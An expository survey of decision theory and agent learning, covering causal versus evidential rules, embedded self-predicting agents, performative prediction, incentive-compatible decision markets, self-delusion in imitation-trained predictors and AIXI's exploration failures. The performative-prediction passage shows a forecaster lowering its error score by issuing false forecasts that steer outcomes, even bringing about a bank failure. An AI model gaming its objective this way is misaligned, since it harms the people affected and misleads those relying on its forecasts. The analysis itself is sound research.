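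Anyone who has a deterministic program's source code and inputs can predict its choices with certainty. In principle, any agent in a deterministic world may be just as predictable. Fusco (2023), who defends the causal theory against a formal argument by Adam Elga, emphasises that the laws of nature can serve as predictors.

A buyer could do better by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller can't predict. He would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But the causal rule never requires him to toss the coin, because by his own credences it is at least as good to buy the box he thinks is more likely to be full. If one box always contains an extra cent, he may not even be indifferent between the boxes. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then lose him money, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

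Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't fix the rule either, because no option is ratifiable without an unpredictable coin. Someone who has decided to buy one box would rather have the other, and someone who has decided to buy nothing thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy one.

A better defence, for the two-day version, is that rational people often disagree with their earlier selves. Followers of the causal rule do so in Newcomb's problem once the prediction has been made. Evidential decision theorists do too if both boxes are transparent. They would pay beforehand to be bound to take one box, but they take both once they have seen the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in these cases the agent changes her mind because, between the two decisions, she loses her influence over the contents or her choice stops being evidence about them. Nothing like this happens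 between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer changes his view of the purchase only because it has become his present choice.

On Monday, he could instead adopt the plan that seems best to him and keep to it on Tuesday. This would avoid the certain loss, because buying nothing is better than paying 20 cents to buy nothing. But it wouldn't help when the seller makes only Tuesday's offer, and it makes the right choice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the best plan as of Thursday, she takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the prediction, and she would take both.

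Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who has several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He can decline both boxes here and still take both in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that the offer is a devastating counterexample to the orthodox causal rule, but not to every theory that recommends two-boxing. This seems right for predictable agents who can't randomise, though buying a box is a good bet for someone the seller can't predict.

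### Agents that predict their own actions

Most theories of learning agents separate the agent from the environment it learns about. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and rewards. They call each hypothesis of such an agent a *universe*. A universe λ gives a probability λ(a | h) that the agent will take action a after history h, and a probability λ(e | h, a) that it will then observe e.

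The agent therefore learns from its own actions as well as from what it observes. If w(λ | h) is the weight it gives to a universe after history h, then considering action a changes the weight to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / Σ w(λ′ | h) λ′(a | h),

where the sum is over all the universes λ′. Its prediction is

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a),

and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to ρ. This is an evidential rule. A causal version would leave the weights unchanged when the agent considers an action.

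We can see the difference in the earlier case of two prisoners, each of whom may confess or stay silent. Suppose both are copies of one program, which knows of two possible universes. In one, each copy independently stays silent with probability 0.9, and in the other, each confesses with probability 0.9. The program gives the universes equal weight. If it considers staying silent, the weight of the silent universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that its copy stays silent is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it considers confessing, the probability is 0.18. The expected sentences are:

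| Choice | Weights updated on the action | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2.26 years | 4.5 years |
| Confess | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |

Neither prisoner influences the other in either universe. The connection comes entirely from the program's uncertainty about what kind of program it is.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential version. It lets similar agents cooperate in ways the causal version doesn't, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. Like any evidential rule, it also avoids the instability in Damascus and leads an agent to decline the seller's boxes. These points wouldn't persuade a two-boxer, who rejects the evidential rule for other reasons.

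An agent can predict its own actions without showing this behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It therefore doesn't treat its actions as evidence about other agents.

The rule needs every action to have a positive probability after every history, because otherwise calculating ρ(e | h, a) would require dividing by zero. An agent that is certain it won't take an action therefore can't evaluate that action. Meulemans and colleagues point out that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to give every action a positive probability.

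The ideal version of the agent plans by looking for the best policy among all possible ones, without using its forecast of its own behaviour. A more practical version chooses only its next action and assumes that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. It values each action at the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the future it predicts after that action. If it has learned that it tends to improve its choices, it expects further improvement. Under additional assumptions, it ends up choosing as well as an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead.

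If the agent gives positive weight to the universe it is in, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. But that universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's starting beliefs or its way of planning changes the probabilities it has to learn. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter introduced in 2025, also predicts actions and observations together, but it doesn't meet the positive-weight condition because its own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct a larger set of hypotheses that does include the agent.

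As the agent becomes confident of what it will do, its estimates for the other actions come to depend on unlikely hypotheses. Suppose the program is 98% confident that both copies always confess, and gives the remaining 2% to a universe where both choose at random. If it stayed silent, it would learn that it is in the random universe, where its copy is as likely to stay silent as to confess. It would expect 4.5 years if it stayed silent and almost 5 if it confessed, so it should stay silent. But if the remaining 2% goes to a universe where only its own choice is random and its copy always confesses, it would expect 8 years if it stayed silent, so it should confess. The program predicts the same outcome in both cases, with almost the same confidence, but it chooses differently because it would explain an unexpected action differently.

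## How forecasting differs from acting

A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat forecasting and choosing as separate tasks. She estimates the chance of rain, then picks the better option at that probability. Her umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so by evening she knows how both options would have turned out. She can also use old weather records to test umbrella rules that nobody has ever followed. These advantages disappear when the action influences the outcome, or when people react to the forecast itself.

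### Predicting first and choosing second

Suppose the annoyance of carrying the umbrella lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1, whether or not it rains, and getting soaked lowers it by 0.5. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home lowers her expected utility by 0.5p, so she should carry it when p is above 0.2. A neighbour who minds the rain more has a lower threshold but can use the same forecast.

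In a passive environment, the only remaining problem is to get the forecast right. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, describes a forecaster with a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, each of which gives a probability to every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster averages them with positive weights that sum to 1:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

For example, the commuter might give equal weight to two hypotheses, that it rains on 10% of days and that it rains on 60%. Her first forecast is 0.35, so she carries the umbrella. After a week with one wet day, the 10% hypothesis has a weight of about 0.96 and her forecast is 0.12, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

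If the true distribution μ is on the list with weight w, then ξ(x) is at least w·μ(x) for every sequence x. So unless w is tiny, the mixture can't assign a very low probability to a sequence that is likely under μ. With probability 1, the mixture's forecast of the next outcome therefore converges to the true probability given the past. Hutter's list can include every computable distribution, with a weight of 2^(−K) for a distribution whose shortest program is K bits long.

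Good forecasts then lead to good choices. Let L be the total loss of someone who knows μ and always makes the best choice, where each loss is between 0 and 1. Hutter's forecaster, who makes the best choice according to ξ, has a total loss of

L × (1 + O(√(K/L))),

so the extra loss is of order √(KL). When L grows from 100 to 10,000, the extra loss grows tenfold but falls from the order of 0.1√K to 0.01√K as a fraction of L. In the long run, starting out ignorant costs the forecaster almost nothing in relative terms.

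The best response to a forecast is still optimal when the forecaster's action affects the loss but not the outcome. Carrying an umbrella, for example, affects whether you get wet but not whether it rains. When actions do affect outcomes, the best choice for today may leave worse choices for tomorrow. The records also don't show what would have happened under actions nobody took. A boiler owner who never books a service can learn to forecast her boiler's breakdowns perfectly and still have no idea how it would do if serviced.

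### Forecasts that people react to

A forecaster can influence an outcome just by publishing a forecast. Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p that a bank will fail this year. Worried depositors withdraw their money, so the true chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.5p. If the newspaper announces 0.1, the chance is 0.25, and if it announces 0.8, the chance is 0.6. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

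Forecasters often measure their performance by squared error, which here is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it doesn't. With a true chance of q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how far the forecast is from the true chance. In a passive environment the forecaster can't change q, so it minimizes expected error by announcing q. But the newspaper influences both terms. Announcing 0.4 makes the second term zero, for an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 0 makes the true chance 0.2, for an expected error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The false forecast has the lower expected error because it makes the outcome more predictable.

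The false forecast also helps the bank, but only by coincidence. For a weaker bank, whose chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-confirming forecast is 0.6 and again has an expected error of 0.24. The error is now lowest at p = 1, where it is 0.20 and the chance of failure is 0.8. A newspaper that cared only about its forecasting record would announce that the bank was certain to fail, and would probably bring the failure about.

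### Retraining on the results

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such cases. Their main example is a lender that charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model considers risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the expected loss on the data that the model itself gives rise to:

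PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if using it produces data on which no other model would have a lower expected loss. For the first bank, 0 is the optimal forecast and 0.4 is the stable one.

Stability has the same form as Jeffrey's test of whether a choice is ratifiable, and optimality has the same form as the evidential rule.

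Companies whose data keep changing usually retrain their models. The newspaper could do the same. It announces 0, finds that 20% of such banks fail, and announces 0.2 the next year. Then 30% fail, so it announces 0.3, followed in later years by 0.35, 0.375 and so on. Each step halves the distance to 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

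Here ε measures how strongly the data depend on the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd, measured by how much probability must be shifted, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks. For the newspaper, ε is 0.5, which is why the distance halves.

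If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam with probability p, and enough drivers stay away that the true chance is 1 − p. Then ε = 1, and a service that starts with a forecast of 0.2 will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. There may also be no stable forecast. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, again adapted to traffic, every driver stays away if the forecast is at least 0.5 and every driver comes if it is lower, so there is a jam whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and an empty road otherwise.

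If the data respond only weakly to the model, a stable model is also close to optimal. To see why, suppose the newspaper changes its forecast from 0.4 to 0. If the chance of failure stayed at 0.4, the expected error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But the chance falls to 0.2, which brings the error down to 0.20. In general, moving a distance d from a stable point raises the expected loss by at least γd²/2 if the data stay fixed. The change in the data then lowers it by at most Lεd, where L is a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. The move can reduce the loss overall only if d is at most 2Lε/γ, so no optimal point can be further than this from a stable one. For the newspaper, this maximum distance is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

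With a stronger response, retraining can converge to the worst possible model, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8p. Since 0.8 is less than 1, the newspaper's forecasts converge to the stable point, 0.5. But the expected error there is 0.25, higher than for any other forecast:

| Chance of failure | Stable forecast | Its expected error | Forecast with the lowest error | Its expected error |
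|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.10 |

In the last row, announcing 0 makes the chance of failure 0.1 and announcing 1 makes it 0.9. The two forecasts have the same expected error, but depositors would prefer the first. Performative risk measures only how well the model predicts, so a lender or newspaper that cares about the outcome has to include it separately in the loss function.

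### Later work on performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues already covered loan applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by closing a credit line, without becoming more likely to repay. A performatively optimal model is then the lender's best policy, given how applicants will respond to it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, notes that most of the field's models derive the response from what applicants want. Performative prediction assumes only that the response changes smoothly as the predictive model changes, so it can also cover traffic or bank runs, but it can't predict the response to a new kind of model.

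*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic for neural networks, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and applicants who see only the predictions would react to both the same way.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys methods researchers have since proposed for reaching a stable point. One method penalizes moving far from the previous model. If the traffic service gives equal weight to fitting the new data and to staying near its old forecast, it moves from 0.2 to 0.5, halfway to the observed 0.8, and stops there. Another method trains on a range of distributions around an estimate when the true distribution is uncertain.

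Neither method guarantees that a stable model is a good one. According to the survey, stable points can be far from optimal, and retraining can end at different points depending on where it starts. For example, suppose depositors panic only if the forecast is at least 0.5, and the bank's chance of failure is 0.9 if they panic and 0.1 if they don't. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are stable forecasts, and the newspaper's first forecast determines which one it reaches.

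### Paying for forecasts about several actions

So far the forecaster has published a single number. A decision maker usually wants a forecast for each available action, and may have to pay an expert for them. If the outcome doesn't depend on what anyone does, paying the expert is easy. One method is the *quadratic score*,

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(i)²,

where p is the forecast, ω is the outcome that occurs and the sum is over all outcomes. If the expert believes q but reports r, her expected score is lower than if she had reported q by Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ)². She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, and a score with this property is *strictly proper*. In a *prediction market* based on such a score, experts revise a public forecast in turn, and each is paid the score of her forecast minus the score of the one before it.

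The economist Robin Hanson proposed extending this to decisions. In a *decision market*, each action has its own prediction market. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the markets for the other actions. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this design gives experts a reason to lie.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The last expert to trade agrees with the market about wind but not about solar:

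| | Market's probability of a profit | Expert's probability of a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the forecast for wind. Suppose she instead reports her true belief about solar but says that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then chooses solar, so nobody tests her false claim about wind, and she expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

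An expert can also benefit from lying when there is no market. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and receives the quadratic score for her forecast of its outcome. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while a bad action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An honest forecast has an expected score of 1/4 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so she recommends the bad action. Like the newspaper, she has an incentive to make outcomes predictable, but her forecast is accurate and only her recommendation is dishonest.

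A better scoring rule can't solve this on its own. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider two experts who disagree only about an action the company is certain not to take. Any report has the same expected score for both experts, because they agree about everything the company will observe. So no scoring rule can make honesty the single best report for both. A strictly proper decision market, in which honesty is always the single best report, must therefore give every action some chance of being chosen.

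### Taking a chance on every action

Chen and colleagues also show that this is enough. The decision maker draws the action at random, gives each action a positive probability, and divides the score by the probability of the action she drew. If an action has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, its forecast is scored only a tenth of the time, so its score is multiplied by ten. The expert's expected score is then the same as if she had tried every action and scored every forecast.

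Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expert is honest, solar has a probability of 0.1, and her expected score is

0.1 × (2/9) / 0.1 = 2/9.

If she lies about wind, solar has a probability of 0.9 and again contributes 2/9. But the company now has a 0.1 chance of choosing wind and scoring her false forecast, which contributes −2 × (2/5)² = −0.32. Her total is about −0.10, so she no longer benefits from lying.

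This method has two drawbacks. The company sometimes has to choose an option it knows is worse, here solar with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of wind with 2/5. It can do this less often by lowering the probability of choosing solar, but then the possible payments grow. If an expert changes the solar forecast from 2/3 to zero and the investment loses money, her score improves by 8/9. The company owes her 8.9 if it chose solar with probability 0.1, and 89 if it chose solar with probability 0.01. The amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the preferred action as often as the budget allows.

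The expert must also care only about her expected payment, since a tiny chance of a large sum may not appeal to a cautious person. If she can trade more than once, she may still mislead the other experts early and profit from correcting them later.

Randomising does little harm when the decisions are small and frequent. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same weighting for programs that repeatedly choose an action in changing situations. Randomising is much less attractive for a company that will build one power plant, and the company may also find it hard to convince experts that it would go through with the worse option.

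### Selling the adviser a share

If the company only needs to know what to do, it can give the adviser a share of the profits and follow her recommendation every time. She then wants what the company wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what else the company can learn from her without spoiling this incentive. Their answer is a single number, the expected utility of the recommended action. (She can also forecast facts that the company will observe before it acts, because her advice doesn't influence those.)

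They prove that any payment scheme that never rewards bad advice amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project makes a profit. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If the adviser recommends wind, each share is worth 40 cents to her, so she buys 40 of them. They cost $8.20 and pay $16 on average, for an expected gain of $7.80. If she recommends solar, she buys 33 shares and expects to gain $5.39. She therefore recommends wind, and the company can infer from her purchase that she thinks wind has a 40% chance of making a profit.

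Three investments show why the company can't also pay her to reveal the rest of the distribution. The first returns $50 for certain. The second returns nothing or $100, with equal probability. The third returns nothing, $50 or $100, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is the same as tossing a coin to choose between the first two. All three are worth $50 on average, so an honest forecast must earn the adviser the same amount on average for each. Otherwise she would recommend the one that paid her best, even if another became slightly better for the company.

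Now suppose the payment strictly rewards accuracy. Whichever way the coin landed, her forecast for the third investment would earn less than the honest forecast she would give if she knew the result. On average, it must earn less than the forecasts for the other two investments. The three payments can't be equal, so the company has to give up one of its aims.

The adviser's share costs the company part of its profit, and the company learns nothing from her purchase about the option she rejected. If several experts give advice, none may *short-sell* the project (bet on its failure), because that would reward bad advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that the company can't generally pay experts according to how much they change its mind. An expert whose evidence made no difference may have to earn as much as one whose evidence changed the decision.

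An adviser may also have a stake in the decision apart from any payment for her forecast. Craig Boutilier considers this case in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). If the adviser sells solar panels and would earn $5,000 from a solar plant, the company could pay her $5,000 when it chooses wind, so that she doesn't care which it chooses. In Boutilier's model, the decision doesn't influence the outcome she forecasts, so the company can check her forecast whichever plant it builds.

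### Rival forecasters and independent evidence

To avoid both randomising and giving away shares, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete for a fixed total, so that one gains only what another loses. In the simplest version, each of two forecasters earns her own score minus the other's. The earlier example was a choice between a good action with four equally likely outcomes and a bad action with a certain outcome. If both forecasters are honest and equally well informed, their scores are equal whichever action the decision maker takes, so each earns zero. Neither gains by steering the decision towards the predictable action, and the decision maker can always take the action she prefers.

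The assumption that the forecasters are equally well informed matters. The expert in the solar market also earned the difference between her score and someone else's, and she lied because she knew more about solar than the market did. Rewarding forecasters by a simple difference between scores therefore doesn't help when one of them has private information about only some of the actions.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats Hudson's competition, randomised choice and compensation payments as interchangeable ways to get an outcome that the advice can't distort. Sometimes such an outcome is available without any special arrangement. Suppose the company can measure next year's wind and sunshine and calculate from them what each kind of plant would have earned. It can then pay the adviser according to how well her recommendation would have done, whether or not it followed her advice. The measurements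 are the same whichever plant it builds, so this part of the problem is passive again.

### Predictors that take their own actions as evidence

A program can learn from records of an expert's behaviour to forecast what the expert will do. The forecaster can then be turned into an agent by having it take whatever action it predicts, but this can go wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using examples that include language models of the time such as GPT-3.

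In the simplest case, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program trained on records of many games learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. As a spectator, the program predicts perfectly. When the expert opens box 1, the program assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being there.

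Now suppose the program plays the game itself, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each choice probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then uses the same conditional probability as before, it will be certain that the prize is in box 1, when the correct probability is 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them, but the program's choice is not. The program should therefore use P(prize | do(a)) instead of P(prize | a).

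The records alone don't show which of the two predictions is right, because that depends on what causes what. If an assistant secretly put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the records would look the same, but the program's prediction of a prize every time would be right.

The error can persist when the program sees the results of its choices. Ortega and colleagues simulate a game with five slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the program picks machine 3. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should then change as follows:

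| | Treating the choice as the expert's | Using only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |

In the middle column, the program raises its probability that machine 3 is the best after losing on it. An expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each play therefore at least doubles the odds of machine 3 against any other machine, whatever the result. In one simulated run, the program chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another it settled mostly on machine 2, and in a third it happened to find machine 1. When the program treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing machine 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the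 arithmetic in the table explains it.

The same thing can happen in conversation. Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's chatbot what is on the menu, and the model answers "cheeseburgers" without any information about the menu. The people who wrote such answers in its training data had usually seen the menu they were describing. The model's answer then becomes part of the text it uses to predict its next answer, which makes it more likely to say cheeseburgers again. If developers later train the model on this conversation, they reinforce the mistake.

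Asking a model for a successful result can lead to a similar error. Suppose a user asks a model trained on records of chess games to continue a game so that it ends in a win. A win in the records is evidence that the opponent was weak, so the model may choose moves that work only against weak opponents, even though the user's wish to win is not evidence about the current opponent.

The problem disappears if the program observes everything the expert knew. If the boxes were glass, the program could see the prize, and its own choice would add no evidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical tasks where the observations are nearly this informative.

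Otherwise, they propose changing how the program is trained. The program acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what she would have done at that point. Training adjusts the program's prediction of the expert's action, without treating the program's own action as a correct answer. The program often chooses wrongly during training, so if it treated its own choices as evidence, it would predict badly and training would correct it.

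This requires an expert who is available to respond. With only old records, the program may choose a different action from the recorded one, and the record can't show what would have happened next. Switching to another record that begins with the program's action doesn't help, because the expert in that game chose the action for a reason, so the hidden facts were probably different. Even records of every possible sequence of actions and observations wouldn't solve this. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from such records as an open problem, and thought a solution would need assumptions about the hidden causes.

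An agent can reasonably treat its actions as evidence about what kind of program it is, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do. The program with the two boxes goes wrong because it treats its choice as if someone who had seen the prize had made it.

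## Policies and learning in a reactive environment

A trainer decides each week whether to gallop or rest a horse. These bets are linked because each choice affects both the horse's condition and what she will know about the horse the next week.

### A sequence of decisions as one choice

Suppose two weeks of training remain. A week of galloping is worth 6 to the trainer if the horse stays fit and −10 if it goes lame. A week of rest always leaves it fit and is worth 0. A lame horse recovers over the weekend, so she has the same choice again the following week. She thinks the horse is equally likely to be tough or delicate. A week of galloping lames a tough horse with probability 0.1 and a delicate one with probability 0.7.

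She can find the best plan by starting with the second week. For each thing that might have happened in the first week, she updates by Bayes' rule and works out what a gallop would then be worth:

| First week | Probability the horse is tough | Probability a gallop lames it | Value of a second-week gallop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop, fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | Gallop |
| Gallop, lame | 0.125 | 0.625 | −4 | Rest |
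| Rest, fit | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | Rest |

In the first week, a gallop on its own is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4. But the horse stays fit with probability 0.6, and a second gallop is then worth 2, so the total is −0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. If she rests the horse first, she learns nothing, rests it again, and gets 0. A single week's gallop is a bad bet, but she should still gallop in the first week because she learns from the result whether to do it again.

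The trainer could also make all her decisions on the first morning by choosing a policy. Sunehag and Hutter use this to reduce a sequence of decisions to the case they have already solved. She chooses one policy, one history results, and she receives its total reward, just as if she had taken one action and seen one outcome. They define her preferences at later times by conditioning on the history so far, and conclude that she still maximises expected total reward over the remaining time.

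The number of policies grows very fast with the number of weeks. A two-week policy needs an action for the first week and one for each of the two possible results, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. A three-week policy needs 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies. For ten weeks there are 2¹⁰²³, a number with 308 digits. Backward calculation avoids listing them. Over three weeks, there are 21 histories of actions and results after which the trainer might need to choose, so she compares two actions 21 times.

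Even this is often too much work. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter say that the strict axioms suit an agent that can optimise a plan for its whole life. They mention a program by Veness and colleagues that would have to look about 100,000 steps ahead if it discounted the future by a factor of 0.99999 per step. In practice it looked only as far as the end of the current game, and its designers added random moves so that it would keep exploring. They had to add them because an agent that looks only a short way ahead can miss the value of exploring. If the trainer looked only one week ahead, she would rest the horse in both weeks and never find out whether it was tough.

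### One bet, many distributions

The reward for each week is part of what happens, so a complete history already contains its total reward. Here are the histories that can result from three of the policies, with their probabilities:

| History | Total reward | Gallop, repeat only if fit | Gallop both weeks | Rest, then gallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop, fit; gallop, fit | 12 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
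| Gallop, fit; gallop, lame | −4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Gallop, lame; gallop, fit | −4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Gallop, lame; gallop, lame | −20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gallop, lame; rest, fit | −10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest, fit; gallop, fit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rest, fit; gallop, lame | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Expected total | | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The second column is a bet on histories. Her choice of policy changes only the probabilities, not the bet. This is the reverse of the race track, where the bettor chose among payoffs and the same probability distribution applied to every ticket.

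One sentence in the 2015 paper appears to deny this. Sunehag and Hutter number the histories i and the policies j, and write that the bet xᵢ "does depend on j". The word "not" is probably missing. They explain that the rewards are part of the history, which is a reason for the bet to be the same under every policy. Their formula for a policy's value also puts the index j on the probabilities, not the rewards.

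The theorem about choosing between actions gives each policy its own distribution, and the four conditions don't require these distributions to be consistent with one another. The trainer might think that a first-week gallop lames the horse with probability 0.4 if she plans to rest it afterwards, but 0.5 if she plans to gallop it again. The definition of a reactive environment excludes this. In a tree, each outcome depends only on the actions that lead up to it, so any weighted average of trees gives the first gallop the same probability of laming the horse under both plans. The trainer also has fewer probabilities to specify. Eight separate distributions over the four possible pairs of results would require 24 numbers, while a weighted average of trees requires only 10, one for each action after each history. The assumption is safe with a horse, which can't know what she plans to do later,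 but it would fail with a predictor who could.

### The Bayesian rule

The trainer's uncertainty was about which of two environments she was in. Let V(ν, π) be the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, and let w(ν) be the weight she gives to that environment. The Bayesian rule is to choose the policy that maximises

Σ w(ν) V(ν, π).

Galloping and repeating only if the horse stays fit is worth 8.36 with a tough horse and −6.76 with a delicate one, which averages 0.8 at equal weights, as before. Learning and exploration arise because a policy can make later actions depend on earlier results, even though the rule has no explicit term for either.

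With a suitable list of environments, this is AIXI, the agent that Hutter proposed as an ideal of general intelligence. Its list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate (strictly, a slightly larger class), and environments with shorter programs get more weight. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ per step, so that the total stays finite. Sunehag and Hutter state that agents of this general form, and only those, satisfy their strict axioms.

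The axioms do not determine which weights to use, and a bad choice can be disastrous. Suppose an agent has a routine that earns a little reward, and it gives nearly all its weight to environments in which any departure from the routine ends all reward forever. It will keep to the routine and so never get evidence against its belief. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that unlucky or malicious choices of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. He also shows that every policy is *Pareto optimal* in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Researchers had cited this property in AIXI's favour, but it does not distinguish AIXI from even the most foolish policy in that class.

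No program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike proves that no program can even converge on them by revising its answer as it runs, although a program can do so for a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

### Accurate forecasts along one path

A passive forecaster that gives the truth some weight ends up with accurate forecasts. The Bayesian agent's forecasts also become accurate, but only for the policy it follows. To show this, Sunehag and Hutter use a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If the agent's mixture gives positive weight to the true environment, then with probability 1 its probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones, assuming it continues with the same policy. If each reward is between 0 and 1, its estimate of that policy's value is then off by at most d/(1 − γ), where d is the largest remaining error in the probability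 of any event. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth.

The theorem gives no such assurance about policies the agent doesn't follow. To see what can go wrong, let the trainer's horse be either so tough that galloping never lames it or so delicate that galloping always does. One gallop would settle the question. Training now goes on indefinitely, with γ = 0.9 per week. If the horse is tough, galloping every week is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. If it is delicate, she loses 10 once and rests it from then on. With a credence c that it is tough, trying a gallop is worth

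60c − 10(1 − c),

which is positive only if c is above 1/7.

Suppose her credence is 0.1 and the horse is in fact tough. She rests it the first week and correctly predicts that it will stay fit. A tough horse and a delicate one respond to rest in the same way, so her credence is still 0.1 the next week, and she rests it again. She makes a perfect forecast every week for the rest of her life, but misses out on a discounted total of 60. A more patient trainer, with γ = 0.99, would try a gallop at any credence above 1/61. But however patient she is, she won't try one if her credence is low enough, even if it is above zero.

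This also happens to AIXI. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau showed that no Bayesian agent with fixed initial weights does so. This surprised people who had considered Bayesian planning the principled way to decide how much to explore. Bayesian planning finds the amount of exploration that is best according to the agent's own beliefs, which can be none, as in the example above.

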